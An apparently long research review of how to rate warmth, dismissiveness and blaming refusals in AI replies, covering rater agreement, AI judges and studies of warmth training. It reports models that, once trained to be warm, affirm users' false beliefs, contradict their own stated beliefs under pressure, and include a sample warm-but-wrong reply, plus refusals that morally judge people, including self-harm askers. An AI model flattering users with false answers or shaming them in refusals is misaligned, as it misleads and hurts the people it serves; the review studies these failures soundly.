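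A developer could probably drop most of Perceived Empathy's six questions about how the person would feel without losing much information. It's hard to imagine a reply that makes someone feel "affirmed" but not "validated". Kumar and colleagues checked for overlap with the variance inflation factor, 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variation in one question's scores that the other questions can predict. The factor exceeded 10 for eight of the nine questions in Perceived Empathy, so the other questions predicted over 90% of the variation in each of those eight. It also exceeded 10 for all three questions in Empathetic Dialogues.

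### Visible features and guesses

The questions also differ in how much the rater has to guess. Kumar and colleagues point out that nobody can observe intentions in a transcript, and that raters tend to agree more when a question concerns something identifiable in the text. On that basis, the main questions fall roughly into three groups:

| What the rater has to judge | Questions |
|---|---|
| Features of the text | Exploring the person's experience (EPITOME); practical advice, emotional support (Perceived Empathy); encouraging elaboration, paraphrasing, unsolicited advice, self-focus (Lend an Ear) |
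| The recipient's likely feelings | Understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for, seen (Perceived Empathy) |
| The responder's feelings, understanding or effort | Empathy (Empathetic Dialogues); warmth or concern, understanding (EPITOME); effort (Perceived Empathy) |

Raters using EPITOME judge whether a reply expresses or alludes to warmth. They can point to words in the reply, but they still have to interpret an allusion. The question about effort makes little sense for a language model, which can produce a long, careful-looking reply as easily as a short one.

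Validating emotions and dismissing them both fall between the groups. A rater can underline "it's not a big deal", but whether the phrase is dismissive depends on what the user wrote. It would reassure someone who has apologised for a typo but dismiss the feelings of an employee whose manager read out their mistake to the team. Raters therefore need to see the user's message, and asking them to copy out the words that led them to give a high score would make their judgement easier to check.

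Warmth is by definition the reader's inference, so a form that asks only about visible features measures what usually causes warmth rather than warmth itself. A sensible form has one question about the overall impression and several about features that might explain it.

### Ways a reply can be dismissive

A dismissive reply treats the person's feelings, question or request as not worth attention. Dismissiveness is different from a lack of warmth. A plain draft of the employee's email, with no greeting or sympathy, is not very warm, but it takes the request seriously. "Oh, you poor thing, don't give it another thought" is affectionate but dismisses the problem.

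Combining warmth and dismissiveness into one score hides the difference between a reply that has neither and a reply that has both. In their 2026 experiment, Kumar and colleagues added up the scores for the three helpful behaviours in Lend an Ear and subtracted the scores for the three unhelpful ones. Each behaviour is scored from 1 to 5, so a reply that shows none of the six gets 3 − 3 = 0. A reply that strongly validates a feeling in one sentence and strongly dismisses it in the next gets (5 + 1 + 1) − (5 + 1 + 1), which is also 0. The total worked well enough for comparing groups of participants, but as a training label it would give a bland reply and a hurtful one the same value.

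The existing schemes also leave some forms of dismissal uncovered. The examples below are possible replies to the employee who feels sick about the meeting and wants help with an email:

| Form | Example | Existing question |
|---|---|---|
| Minimising the feeling | "It was only one mistake." | Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) |
| Generalising it | "This happens in every job." | Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) |
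| Unrequested advice | "You should start looking for another job." | Unsolicited advice (Lend an Ear) |
| Turning to oneself | "As an AI, I don't have a manager, so I can't relate." | Self-focus (Lend an Ear) |
| Condescension | "Part of growing up is learning to take feedback." | None |
| Curtness | "Draft below." | None; effort (Perceived Empathy) comes closest |
| A refusal that blames the asker | "I won't help you attack your manager." | None |

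Minimising often comes from an attempt to cheer someone up. Kumar and colleagues' instructions to their AI raters include the case of a person who has lost their job at 52 and feels scared. The supporter answers that 52 is still young and asks about unemployment benefits. Both remarks may be true and kindly meant, but the supporter doesn't acknowledge the fear.

Generalising is the form of dismissiveness that people most easily mistake for sympathy. In one Lend an Ear conversation, the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts marked this as dismissing emotions because it treated one person's bad experience as something everybody has. Four crowd workers each gave it a different label: validating emotions, encouraging elaboration, demonstrating understanding and dismissing emotions.

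Yet the same AI instructions recommend a very similar sentence, "We all need help sometimes", for someone who thinks they ought to be coping by now. The likely difference is that the recommended sentence follows an acknowledgement of the person's hesitation and removes a reason for shame, whereas the other is used instead of responding to what the person said. A rule that marks every "we all" as dismissive would mislabel the recommended sentence, so a codebook should include both examples.

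Ratings of advice are harder to carry over from these schemes to an AI assistant. In the 2026 experiment, the AI partner was instructed to act like someone who wanted to feel heard, so nearly all advice was unwanted. Giving it was also a common fault, and when participants received feedback from an AI coach, 24.2% of the coach's sentences discouraged giving advice, compared with 5.3% that discouraged dismissiveness and 4.3% that discouraged self-focus. But most people who write to an assistant want something done. The employee asked for an email, so a rater who marked the draft down as unsolicited advice would be penalising the help the employee requested. On the form, raters should first note what the user asked for, and then answer a question about advice that goes beyond it.

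A person turns a conversation to themselves by telling their own story, while a language model is more likely to do so by discussing its nature or limitations. It would be worse for the model to invent an anecdote, because the anecdote would also be untrue.

Condescension is hard to rate because it often looks warm. Kumar and colleagues note that the same phrasing can validate someone in one context and patronise them in another. They also warn against "should" in their instructions to AI raters, because it can make the supporter sound like an authority who knows better. One person who compared replies for Cheng and colleagues disliked an AI being "patronizing" by pretending to care. Raters asked about sympathy would give such a reply a high score, so they need a separate question about condescension.

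Whether a curt reply is dismissive depends on the request. Ibrahim and colleagues trained a second set of models on replies in a "cold" style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral, none of which is dismissive in itself. A one-line answer suits a question about renaming a file, but someone who has just described a humiliation may reasonably conclude from such an answer that nobody read that part of the message.

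### Refusals that blame the asker

None of the four schemes covers refusals, because the people in those conversations were offering comfort and had nothing to refuse. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, fill the gap with a taxonomy based on how people soften or sharpen a "no". A rater codes each reply in three steps:

1. Did the reply do what the user asked, fully, partly or not at all? Only replies that did none of it go on to the next steps.
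2. What reason did it give? The options are no reason, a lack of ability, the model's own rules, or the harm or wrongness of the request.
3. How did it refuse? The rater notes whether the refusal was explicit or implied, and then marks any of 11 features, such as an apology, an expression of empathy, an alternative or a moral judgement.

Suppose a user wants a message that will make a former partner feel guilty for leaving. Under the taxonomy, a rater would probably code four possible refusals like this:

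| Refusal | Reason | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | None | Apology |
| "My guidelines don't allow me to write this." | The model's rules | None |
| "I won't write this. What you're asking for is manipulative, and it would be better to respect her decision." | Wrongness of the request | Negative stance; normative suggestion |
| "I won't write something meant to make her feel guilty. Here is a draft about how much the break-up hurt you." | Wrongness of the request | Alternative supplied |

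The last two refusals give the same kind of reason, but only the third judges the person. The relevant code, "negative stance", applies when a refusal presents the request or the intention behind it as wrong, but not when it only names a type of content the model won't produce. A "normative suggestion" implies the same judgement less directly by proposing a different action as morally better.

Li, Wang and colleagues gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, and used GPT-5.5 to code the 3,200 replies. The models did none of what the user asked in 77% of cases. They cited the harm or wrongness of the request in 70% of those refusals, gave no reason in 23%, cited their rules in 6% and cited a lack of ability in 1%. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, but by early 2026 this had fallen to between 0 and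 4%. The refusals were often constructive, however, as the models supplied an alternative in 39% of them and offered a different kind of help in 55%.

Moral judgement is acceptable in some refusals, such as a reply to someone who asks how to injure a person with a knife. It is more worrying that about 40% of refusals to prompts about suicide and self-harm took a negative stance. Clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude towards people who self-harm, many of whom already feel ashamed. The study measured only the wording of the refusals, so it can't show how they made users feel or whether they caused harm.

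Negative stance is the more reliable of the two codes for labelling. GPT-5.5's agreement with the human labels (kappa) was 0.79 for negative stance and 0.59 for normative suggestion. Claude Opus 4.8, a second judge, found only 6 of the 20 normative suggestions that people marked. A developer who wants one question about blame could ask whether the refusal describes the person's request or motive as wrong, and separately check whether the refusal policy calls for that.

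### An automatic warmth score

Rating thousands of replies by hand is slow, so Ibrahim and colleagues tracked warmth during training with SocioT, a measure that Cheng and colleagues had developed. It relies on a language model's sense of who would be likely to say something. The score for a text s is

T(s) = log( P₊(s) / P₋(s) )

P₊(s) is the sum of the probabilities that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gives to the text after each of "The friend said", "The lover said", "The mentor said" and "The idol said". P₋(s) is the same sum for "The stranger said", "The enemy said", "The examiner said" and "The dictator said". The software calculates each sum 100 times and averages the results.

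Any particular text is extremely improbable, but the score depends only on the ratio of the two sums. If the sums are 6 × 10⁻⁴⁰ and 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰, the score is log(1.5) = 0.41, so the text is 1.5 times as likely with the warm speakers as with the cold ones. In the published formula, each probability covers the opening phrase as well as the text, so a common phrase counts for more than a rare one. A score of zero is therefore not a reliable neutral point, and comparing the scores of two replies is safer than interpreting either score alone.

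To test SocioT, Cheng and colleagues had four students familiar with the project label 60 model replies and 60 web texts as warm or cold. Texts that most of the students labeled warm scored clearly higher on average. This result supports using SocioT to compare large sets of replies, as Ibrahim and colleagues did with 1,500 replies from each version of a model, but it doesn't show that SocioT can identify the warmer of two similar replies, which a preference label requires.

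SocioT misses a good deal of what matters for tone:

- It reads only the first 300 characters, less than a fifth of the average HelpSteer3 reply. A sympathetic opening followed by a lecture would score as warm.
- It never sees the user's message, so it can't detect unrequested advice or a feeling that the reply ignored.
- It partly measures topic and grammar. High scores go with "you" and other personal pronouns, and low scores with long words and politics. One of the high-scoring examples is a question about how to talk to a friend about their boyfriend.
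- It measures the relationship that the words suggest, and friends can be dismissive. "Oh, come on, everyone gets told off" is something a friend might well say.

It also takes no account of whether the reply is true, and it reflects the American English that GPT-2 learned from.

Warmth by this measure differs from preference. Across five collections of preference data, Cheng and colleagues found that the replies people chose were slightly less warm on average than the ones they rejected. But in LMArena's votes, very positive replies beat neutral ones. These are only correlations, and both may be right, since a reply can be cheerful without sounding like a friend. They suggest that developers who want warmth labels have to ask about warmth directly.

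### From stated aims to a rating form

AI companies publish aims for their models' tone, but these are too broad to serve as rating questions. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, OpenAI's aims in early 2025 included "empathetic" and "engaging" models, and Anthropic wrote in 2024 of a "warm relationship" with users. The OpenAI aims come from a version of its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised that document around five values, including honesty and care, and retired much of its detailed guidance on style. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explained that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Raters need judgement too, but if each rater decides separately what "care" requires, their labels will be hard to combine.

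A workable form can be short. Suppose a user writes that sales rose from 40 to 50 and that they reported this as a 20% increase. Their manager corrected it to 25% in front of the whole team. They feel sick about it, still think 20% is right, and want to know who made the mistake. The manager is correct, because the rise of 10 is a quarter of the starting figure. Here are three possible replies:

- **Reply A, warm and right:** "I'm sorry, being corrected in front of everyone is a horrible feeling. Your manager's figure is right, though. The rise is 10 and the starting point was 40, so it's 25%. You divided by the new figure, which is an easy slip to make."
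- **Reply B, warm and wrong:** "I'm so sorry, that sounds horrible. And you were right! Ten out of 50 is 20%. You clearly know your numbers, and you deserved better than that."
- **Reply C, curt and right:** "25%. Divide the rise by the starting figure: 10/40."

Raters answer five questions on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). They see the user's message, and they have the correct answer for the last question. A careful rater might give these scores:

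| Question | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| How friendly would the intent behind this reply seem to the person who wrote the message? | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| To what extent does the reply acknowledge the feelings the person described? | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| To what extent does the reply treat their feelings, question or request as not worth attention? | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| To what extent does the reply talk down to them? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
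| To what extent is the answer correct? | 5 | 1 | 5 |

Reply C gets a 2 for dismissiveness because it answers the question in full but ignores the user's distress. If the user had asked only for the percentage, the reply would get a 1. Adding "It's only a percentage" would raise the score to 4 or 5 without making the reply less correct. Adding "Numbers aren't for everyone" to reply A would raise the score for talking down, even though the rest of the reply is kind.

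Reply A also generalises by calling the error an easy slip to make. The generalisation is reassuring here because it is about the mistake, not the feeling, which the reply has already acknowledged.

The scores still have to be converted into a preference label, and adding them up gives a bad one. If the third and fourth questions are reversed, so that a 1 counts as 5 points and a 2 as 4, the totals are 25 for A, 21 for B and 17 for C. B, which is false, beats C, which is curt but correct, because four of the five questions concern tone. A policy trained on that label would learn to tell upset users that they are right. A safer rule compares correctness first and uses the tone questions only to choose between equally correct replies. This rule ranks A first, C second and B last.

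## Getting reliable ratings of tone

Raters may score the same reply differently even when the questions are clear. The best evidence on who can rate tone comes from the 2025 study by Kumar and colleagues, which compared the four schemes. They collected answers to all 21 questions from three experts, crowd workers and three AI models, then measured how closely the groups agreed.

### Experts, crowd workers and AI judges

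The study used 200 conversations, 50 for each scheme. The experts were two senior communication professors and a junior scholar, all co-authors of the paper. They answered the same questions as the crowd workers after only a brief introduction. The AI models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) had more help than most crowd workers, because their prompt included a guide to empathic communication written by the research team and three example conversations scored by experts.

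Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which in their version squares the differences so that large ones count for more:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between two raters' scores) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

Suppose an expert scores four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a crowd worker scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The average squared difference is 1. The average expected by chance, found by pairing each of the expert's scores with each of the worker's, is 3.5, so the weighted kappa is 1 − 1/3.5 = 0.71. The two raters rank the replies identically and would produce the same preference labels, but the worker's leniency lowers the kappa.

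The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between Gemini and the experts, and 0.33 between the crowd workers and the experts. (The preprint's discussion gives the last figure as 0.20, but the 21 values in its results table have a median of 0.33.) The medians hide large differences between questions:

| Question | Pairs of experts | Gemini and experts | Crowd and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
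| Encouraging elaboration | 0.62–0.73 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Practical advice | 0.69–0.81 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Warmth, compassion or concern | 0.35–0.56 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Validating emotions | 0.25–0.58 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Feeling cared for | 0.39–0.60 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.35–0.51 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Kumar and colleagues compared Gemini with the median of the three experts' scores, which is less noisy than any one expert's, so Gemini's 0.60 doesn't mean that it was a better rater than the experts. A supplementary table, which seems to compare each model with the experts individually, gives medians of 0.53 for Gemini, 0.52 for Claude and 0.40 for GPT-4o. Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026), a news release for the version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, describes the models as almost as good as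 the experts and much better than ordinary people. This description is fair for the better models on average, but not for every question.

The crowd workers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the workers were lenient because they gave supporters credit for meaning well. Some of this leniency would cancel out if the workers chose between two replies instead of scoring one. In Kumar and colleagues' 2026 experiment, laypeople reliably saw more empathy in replies that met the experts' criteria, so low agreement on scores doesn't rule out useful preference labels.

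Kumar and colleagues conclude that neither training crowd workers nor averaging their scores closes the gap with experts, but their result for warmth is an exception. The workers who rated warmth had up to an hour of training, with feedback on 100 ratings, and they agreed with the median expert more closely than the experts agreed with one another. The same workers did less well at rating whether a reply explored the person's experience (0.51, against 0.74–0.84 between experts). The training may not be what helped, because these workers also rated different conversations from the other crowd workers and used a shorter scale. Still, crowd workers may be suitable for a developer who only needs warmth ratings.

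### Why dismissal is harder to rate

The question about dismissing emotions had the lowest agreement for both Gemini and the crowd. In the supplementary table, agreement on this question was also low for all three models, with kappas between 0.05 and 0.14. Asking the models to reason in writing first didn't help.

In 48% of the conversations that experts rated as dismissive (by median score), at least one crowd worker reported the opposite, validation or understanding. The experts never disagreed with one another in this way.

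Agreement is low partly because dismissive conversations are rare. Suppose, for simplicity, that an expert and a judge each mark 5 of 50 conversations as dismissive. Kappa is 0.11 if they agree on one of those conversations, 0.33 if they agree on two, and 0.56 if they agree on three. Gemini's 0.17 would then correspond to between one and two matches, and the typical expert pair's 0.49 to between two and three. A single conversation can therefore change kappa a lot, and the true gap between Gemini and the experts could be much smaller or larger than the measured gap. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the experts rated the same 50 conversations and agreed moderately well.

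The wording probably matters too, because raters had to judge to what extent the supporter dismissed their partner's emotions without being told what counts as dismissing them. Experts can use their training to decide, but crowd workers had only examples. The models had a written guide, but it was much more useful for other questions. Only one of its seven worked examples describes a reply as minimising someone's feelings, while five recommend an open-ended question, which may be why Gemini did so well on encouraging elaboration.

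Missing context is a less likely cause, since the raters could read the whole conversation. Length may have been more of a problem. The conversations had a median of 13 turns and 385 words, and each got one score for dismissiveness. If a supporter wrote one dismissive line among several kind ones, the raters had to decide for themselves whether to score the worst line or the overall impression. Kumar and colleagues did not test these explanations separately. If length is part of the problem, single replies, as in a preference pair, should be easier to judge.

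For now, a developer can't assume that an AI judge that rates warmth well will also detect dismissal. A judge that misses dismissal could reward a reply that is both warm and dismissive when labeling preference pairs. The three models date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones may do better, but a developer would need to compare their ratings with experts' ratings on this question to find out.

### The recipient's rating

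The experts, crowd workers and models were all observers. For one of the four schemes, Perceived Empathy, the people who had shared a problem and received a stranger's reply also answered the six questions about how the reply made them feel. Median agreement with these recipients, measured by kappa, was 0.33 for the crowd workers and 0.11 for the experts.

The experts may have been applying the wrong standard. If warmth is what a reader infers about the writer's intent, the label should record the recipient's inference, and an expert's score is only a prediction of it. A professor who marks down a clumsy but well-meant message may judge its technique correctly but still misjudge how it felt to receive.

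Kumar and colleagues are more cautious. Recipients mostly scored replies 5, 6 or 7 out of 7, perhaps because it felt rude to mark down a stranger who had tried to help. Crowd workers may have been generous for the same reason, in which case the two groups would agree without judging the replies in the same way. The low figure for experts is also hard to interpret, since strictness alone lowers a weighted kappa. It would be more informative to check whether experts and recipients rank the replies in the same order.

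Neither group should have the final say on every question. The recipient knows best how a reply felt, but a comforting reply can do harm later. One psychiatrist in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of telling someone they are doing fine, which may feel supportive but delay treatment for years.

Asking recipients which of two replies they would rather have received would avoid much of the inflation in ratings, because even someone who would politely rate both highly has to choose one.

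### When experts disagree

Experts need to agree with one another if they are to settle the difficult cases. Jafari and colleagues tested whether three psychiatrists would agree when each rated 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute session discussing the scale and practising on examples, they scored the replies from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

The main measure was the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies:

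intraclass correlation = variance between replies / (variance between replies + variance from raters and error)

The reliability of a single psychiatrist's scores was 0.20 for empathy and validation. For the other qualities, it ranged from 0.09, for whether a reply was clear about the AI's limits, to 0.30, for active listening. Researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the reliability for empathy and validation to 0.44, which is still not high.

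Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists valued different things. The first cared most about whether a reply could hurt someone, and the second about whether it would keep the person talking and seeking help. The third emphasised culture and wanted the model to say outright that it was an AI and not a professional. This psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 for clarity about limits. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would have helped, because each position is defensible and the average of the three represents nobody's view.

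Their results may still exaggerate how much the experts would disagree about which of two replies is better. On empathy, the most generous psychiatrist's scores averaged 1.24 points higher than the strictest's. That difference lowers the intraclass correlation, but it would largely disappear if each psychiatrist compared two replies directly. A second measure of agreement was slightly below zero for empathy, and a constant difference in strictness can cause that too, even when raters don't rank the replies in opposite orders.

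Agreement may also have been low because the replies were too alike. All came from four modern models, and even the strictest psychiatrist gave an average score of 3.64 across the eight qualities. If the variance between replies and the variance from raters and error are both 1, the correlation is 0.50. If the variance between replies drops to 0.25 and the other stays the same, the correlation falls to 0.20. Kumar and colleagues used replies written by people, and for three of the four schemes they deliberately included both high- and low-scoring replies. A developer whose policy writes consistently decent replies should expect agreement closer to the psychiatrists' than to the professors'.

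The psychiatrists disagreed most on replies about hallucinations and suicide, where their scores differed from the average by about 0.60 points, and least on those about ADHD, at 0.46. The difference is modest, but experts are least consistent on some of the prompts where developers most want their help.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a much larger review. More than 170 clinicians supported the work, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating the models. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 replies to difficult messages involving psychosis or mania, self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI, and agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

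That range is raw agreement, and OpenAI doesn't say how many replies the clinicians found desirable. If half were, the range corresponds to kappas of 0.42 to 0.54. If 80% were, it corresponds to kappas of 0.09 to 0.28. The verdict covers safety as well as tone, so the clinicians' agreement on tone alone may have been higher or lower.

Disagreement of this size matters less for comparing two models than for labelling single replies. The clinicians found 39–52% fewer undesirable replies from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o, with at least 500 replies in each category. A difference that large can be clear despite noisy verdicts. In labelling, the greater risk is that one expert labels most of the data, because the reward model will then learn that expert's standards.

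### Knowing that an AI wrote the reply

Ratings of tone also depend on who the rater thinks wrote the reply. When raters don't know the source, they often prefer AI replies. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), people rated the empathy of replies to 101 Reddit posts. Replies from three AI models averaged 4.14 to 4.20, and replies from people with a psychology background averaged 3.71. The AI replies also tended to follow a template, which a rater who sees only one or two is unlikely to notice.

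In one experiment in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) compared GPT-4's replies with those of trained crisis-line volunteers, with and without labels showing the source. Without labels, raters scored the AI 0.83 points higher for compassion on a five-point scale and chose its reply 74% of the time. With labels, the gap shrank to 0.38 points and the share to 62%. The raters were again observers, judging replies to short descriptions of other people's experiences.

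Other experiments changed the label while keeping the text the same. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* found that people rated medical advice about a quarter of a standard deviation less empathic when they thought an AI had written it. They were just as critical when they thought a doctor had used AI to help. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found a smaller effect for relationship advice. Among 641 raters, AI-written advice scored 4.13 for quality with a human label and 3.91 with an AI label, and the effect of the label was not significant by the study's strict standard. The researchers had chosen the most human-sounding texts from each source, so raters had few clues to who wrote them besides the label.

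Recipients seem to care about the source as well. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), people imagined a situation and chose whether a human or an AI would respond to it. In three studies, they chose the human 57–62% of the time. Yet they rated the AI's replies as more empathetic, by 0.83 points on a 7-point scale when research assistants had written the human replies and by only 0.18 when the human replies came from a carefully selected set. Wenger and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which people who had shared their own problems rated replies lower if they believed an AI had written them.

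The effect is easy to control in most preference labelling, because when a model wrote both replies in a pair, the source gives neither an advantage. It becomes a problem if a developer mixes human-written and AI-written replies, because raters who guess the source may penalise a reply for it. The safest course is to tell raters that both replies come from an AI assistant. This is also closer to how users will read them, which matters because a sentence such as "I know exactly how you feel" may seem false from a machine even if it would seem warm from a friend.

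### A procedure for rating tone

No study has tested the following procedure as a whole, but each step addresses a problem in the evidence above.

1. **Pilot the questions with experts.** Three experts separately rate about 200 of the policy's replies. Dismissive replies are rare, so the developer should add some written for the purpose, including a few that sound kind. The experts shouldn't discuss their scores until the developer has calculated agreement for each question.

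2. **Drop or rewrite the questions they can't agree on.** A weighted kappa below about 0.40 is a reasonable warning sign. Before dropping a question, the developer should check whether one expert is simply stricter, in which case the question may still work for comparing replies. If the experts disagree on principle, for instance about whether a reply must mention that it comes from an AI, the developer should choose a rule and write it down. Averaging the scores would hide the choice without avoiding it.

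3. **Train annotators on borderline cases.** Obvious insults teach them little. They need pairs of similar sentences where one comforts and the other dismisses, with the experts' reasons. Afterwards, they should rate new replies that the experts have already scored. Anyone who repeatedly mistakes dismissal for sympathy shouldn't label for tone.

4. **Validate the AI judge one question at a time.** The developer should compare the judge with individual experts as well as with their median, and use it only for questions where it does about as well as another expert would. For dismissiveness, it is worth recording how many dismissive replies the judge catches and how many harmless ones it flags. Suppose it catches 60% of the first kind and wrongly flags 5% of the second. If half the test replies are dismissive, 92% of its flags will be correct. If only 10% of ordinary replies are dismissive,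 that falls to 57%. A test set full of dismissive replies can therefore make a judge look more dependable than it will be in use.

5. **Keep the recipient's own rating.** Where possible, the person who wrote the prompt should say which reply they would rather have received and whether either one felt dismissive. The developer should store these answers separately from the experts' scores, because averaging them would hide the cases where the two conflict. For a message about suicide or psychosis, the experts should still decide whether the reply was safe.

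## What happens when warmth is rewarded

A developer who can measure warmth can also train a model to show more of it. Ibrahim and colleagues, whose definition of warmth underlies the rating form above, ran the best-known test of the side effects by training five language models to write more warmly. The models then gave more wrong answers, particularly to users who were sad or mistaken.

### Training models on warmer replies

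Ibrahim and colleagues started with 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that users had made public. They took equal numbers from six categories, including requests that ChatGPT had refused, so that training would not favour one kind of task. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They then trained Llama 8B, Llama 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o to imitate the rewritten replies. Most of the gain in warmth, as measured by SocioT, came in the first two passes through the data, so they tested the models after the second pass.

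Each original model and its warm version answered up to 500 questions from each of four public tests. The warm versions' error rates were 4.9 percentage points higher on general knowledge, 5.4 on conspiracy theories, 8.4 on common misconceptions and 8.6 on medicine. After adjustment for differences between models and tests, the average increase was 7.4 points. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, so an increase of this size is large on the easier tests.

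The researchers also repeated the questions with an added sentence about the user's feelings, beliefs or attitude to the model:

| The user's message | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
| The question and deference to the model | 5.2 points |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 points |
| The question and a false belief | 11 points |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

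Sadness widened the gap, but anger and happiness made no significant difference. In the tests of false beliefs, a user might ask for the capital of France and say they think it is London. The extra 11 points include mistakes the warm models would have made anyway, since the gap in that analysis was 6.8 points when users stated no belief or emotion. A greater tendency to agree with the user therefore accounts for only about 4 of the 11 points.

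The paper's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 percentage points. Of these averages, only those for messages with sadness or a false belief fall within that range, all near the bottom. The paper doesn't explain the range, but the higher figures probably come from the worst combinations of model, test and message. The effect varied between models. In a chart of results averaged over the tests, the scale ends at about 6 points for GPT-4o and about 25 for Qwen 32B. Another headline figure, that warm models are about 40% more likely to affirm false beliefs, is a relative increase. For planning, the average of about 7 points is the better guide, with about 12 for sad users.

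### Ruling out other causes

Training a model to imitate new replies can damage it regardless of their tone. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. They consistently made fewer errors than the warm models, and 79% of the differences were statistically significant. In an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) ran this control on only two models and found significant differences in about 90% of conditions. The lower share after adding GPT-4o is consistent with that model's smaller losses.

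Reply length explains little of the warm models' increase in errors. Their replies averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the originals, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors, but adjusting for length reduces the average increase only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. A developer who ran only these standard tests would therefore have missed the problem.

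Finally, the researchers instructed three models to be warm instead of training them to be. Errors rose again, but the increases were smaller and less consistent. The largest were 14 points for Qwen 32B and 12 for Llama 70B, both when the user stated a false belief.

These controls make a strong case that something in the warm replies caused the errors, but it may not have been warmth itself. GPT-4o wrote the replies, and it may have softened corrections or dropped caveats while adding sympathy. A skilled therapist might write replies that are just as warm without softening anything. Ibrahim and colleagues compared 50 randomly chosen rewrites with the originals. Even if all 50 were faithful, as many as 6% of the full set, or about 220 replies, could have changed the meaning. The researchers acknowledge that their warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth.

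The experiment also used no preference labels or reward. It trained models from 2024 to imitate warm text, so it is only indirect evidence about rewarding warmth. A reward could do more damage, because optimisation exploits any advantage warm replies have. It could also do less, because a developer can reward correctness at the same time.

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that many companies building companion apps will use simple fine-tuning like theirs, though they do not claim that every way of making a model warm would have this effect. They think the experiment could understate the problem, since they trained on general conversations rather than intimate ones. It could also overstate the problem, since few real messages may combine a factual question with personal disclosure and strong feelings.

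### Warmth or forgetting?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that fine-tuning caused much of the decline. They collected 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three small models on them, each with about 8 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on ChatGPT's original replies and another on warm rewrites of those replies.

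Both studies used the same tests of general knowledge, common misconceptions and medicine. Imitating the unchanged replies lowered accuracy by an average of 6.3 points across these tests and the three models, and imitating the warm ones lowered it by 5.9. Warmth therefore did not increase the average loss, although it lowered accuracy by about one extra point in two of the three models.

This result seems to contradict the cold control, but both may be right. Ibrahim and colleagues ran that control only on larger models, with about a tenth of the data. Small models probably forget more easily during fine-tuning, and the smallest model in the earlier study was the only one to lose general knowledge. Forgetting could explain most of the loss in a small model trained on many conversations, but it is a poor explanation for GPT-4o or Llama 70B.

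Shi and colleagues came closer than anyone else to keeping both warmth and accuracy. They built a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions and had GPT-4o write warm replies. Models trained on this set lost an average of only 0.6 points on the same three tests. However, the examples came from the training portions of datasets that largely overlapped with the tests, so the models had been trained on similar questions.

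The models also gained less warmth than they had from the earlier warm training. When GPT-4o rated their replies to mental health questions, two models' scores rose by about 0.1 points, from roughly 3.5, and the third's fell by 0.4. The earlier training had raised the same two models' scores by 0.8 and 0.9. Other measures of empathy were more favourable, and the warm version beat both the original model and a version with mixed tones in 17 of 18 comparisons.

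The most worrying result came from an honesty test, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as its belief. The three models' scores fell by 9, 13 and 23 points after warm training on the smaller set. With only 125 questions, each figure is uncertain, but all three models got worse. A model can thus keep its knowledge but become more likely to contradict it, which a test of plain factual questions won't detect.

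The study's only direct test of a reward for empathy had a similar result. Shi and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, using a reward for empathy and smaller terms for length and quality. The model's empathy scores rose, but its factual recall and honesty fell, and it agreed with users slightly more. This was a single run, so it doesn't show how large the trade-off usually is.

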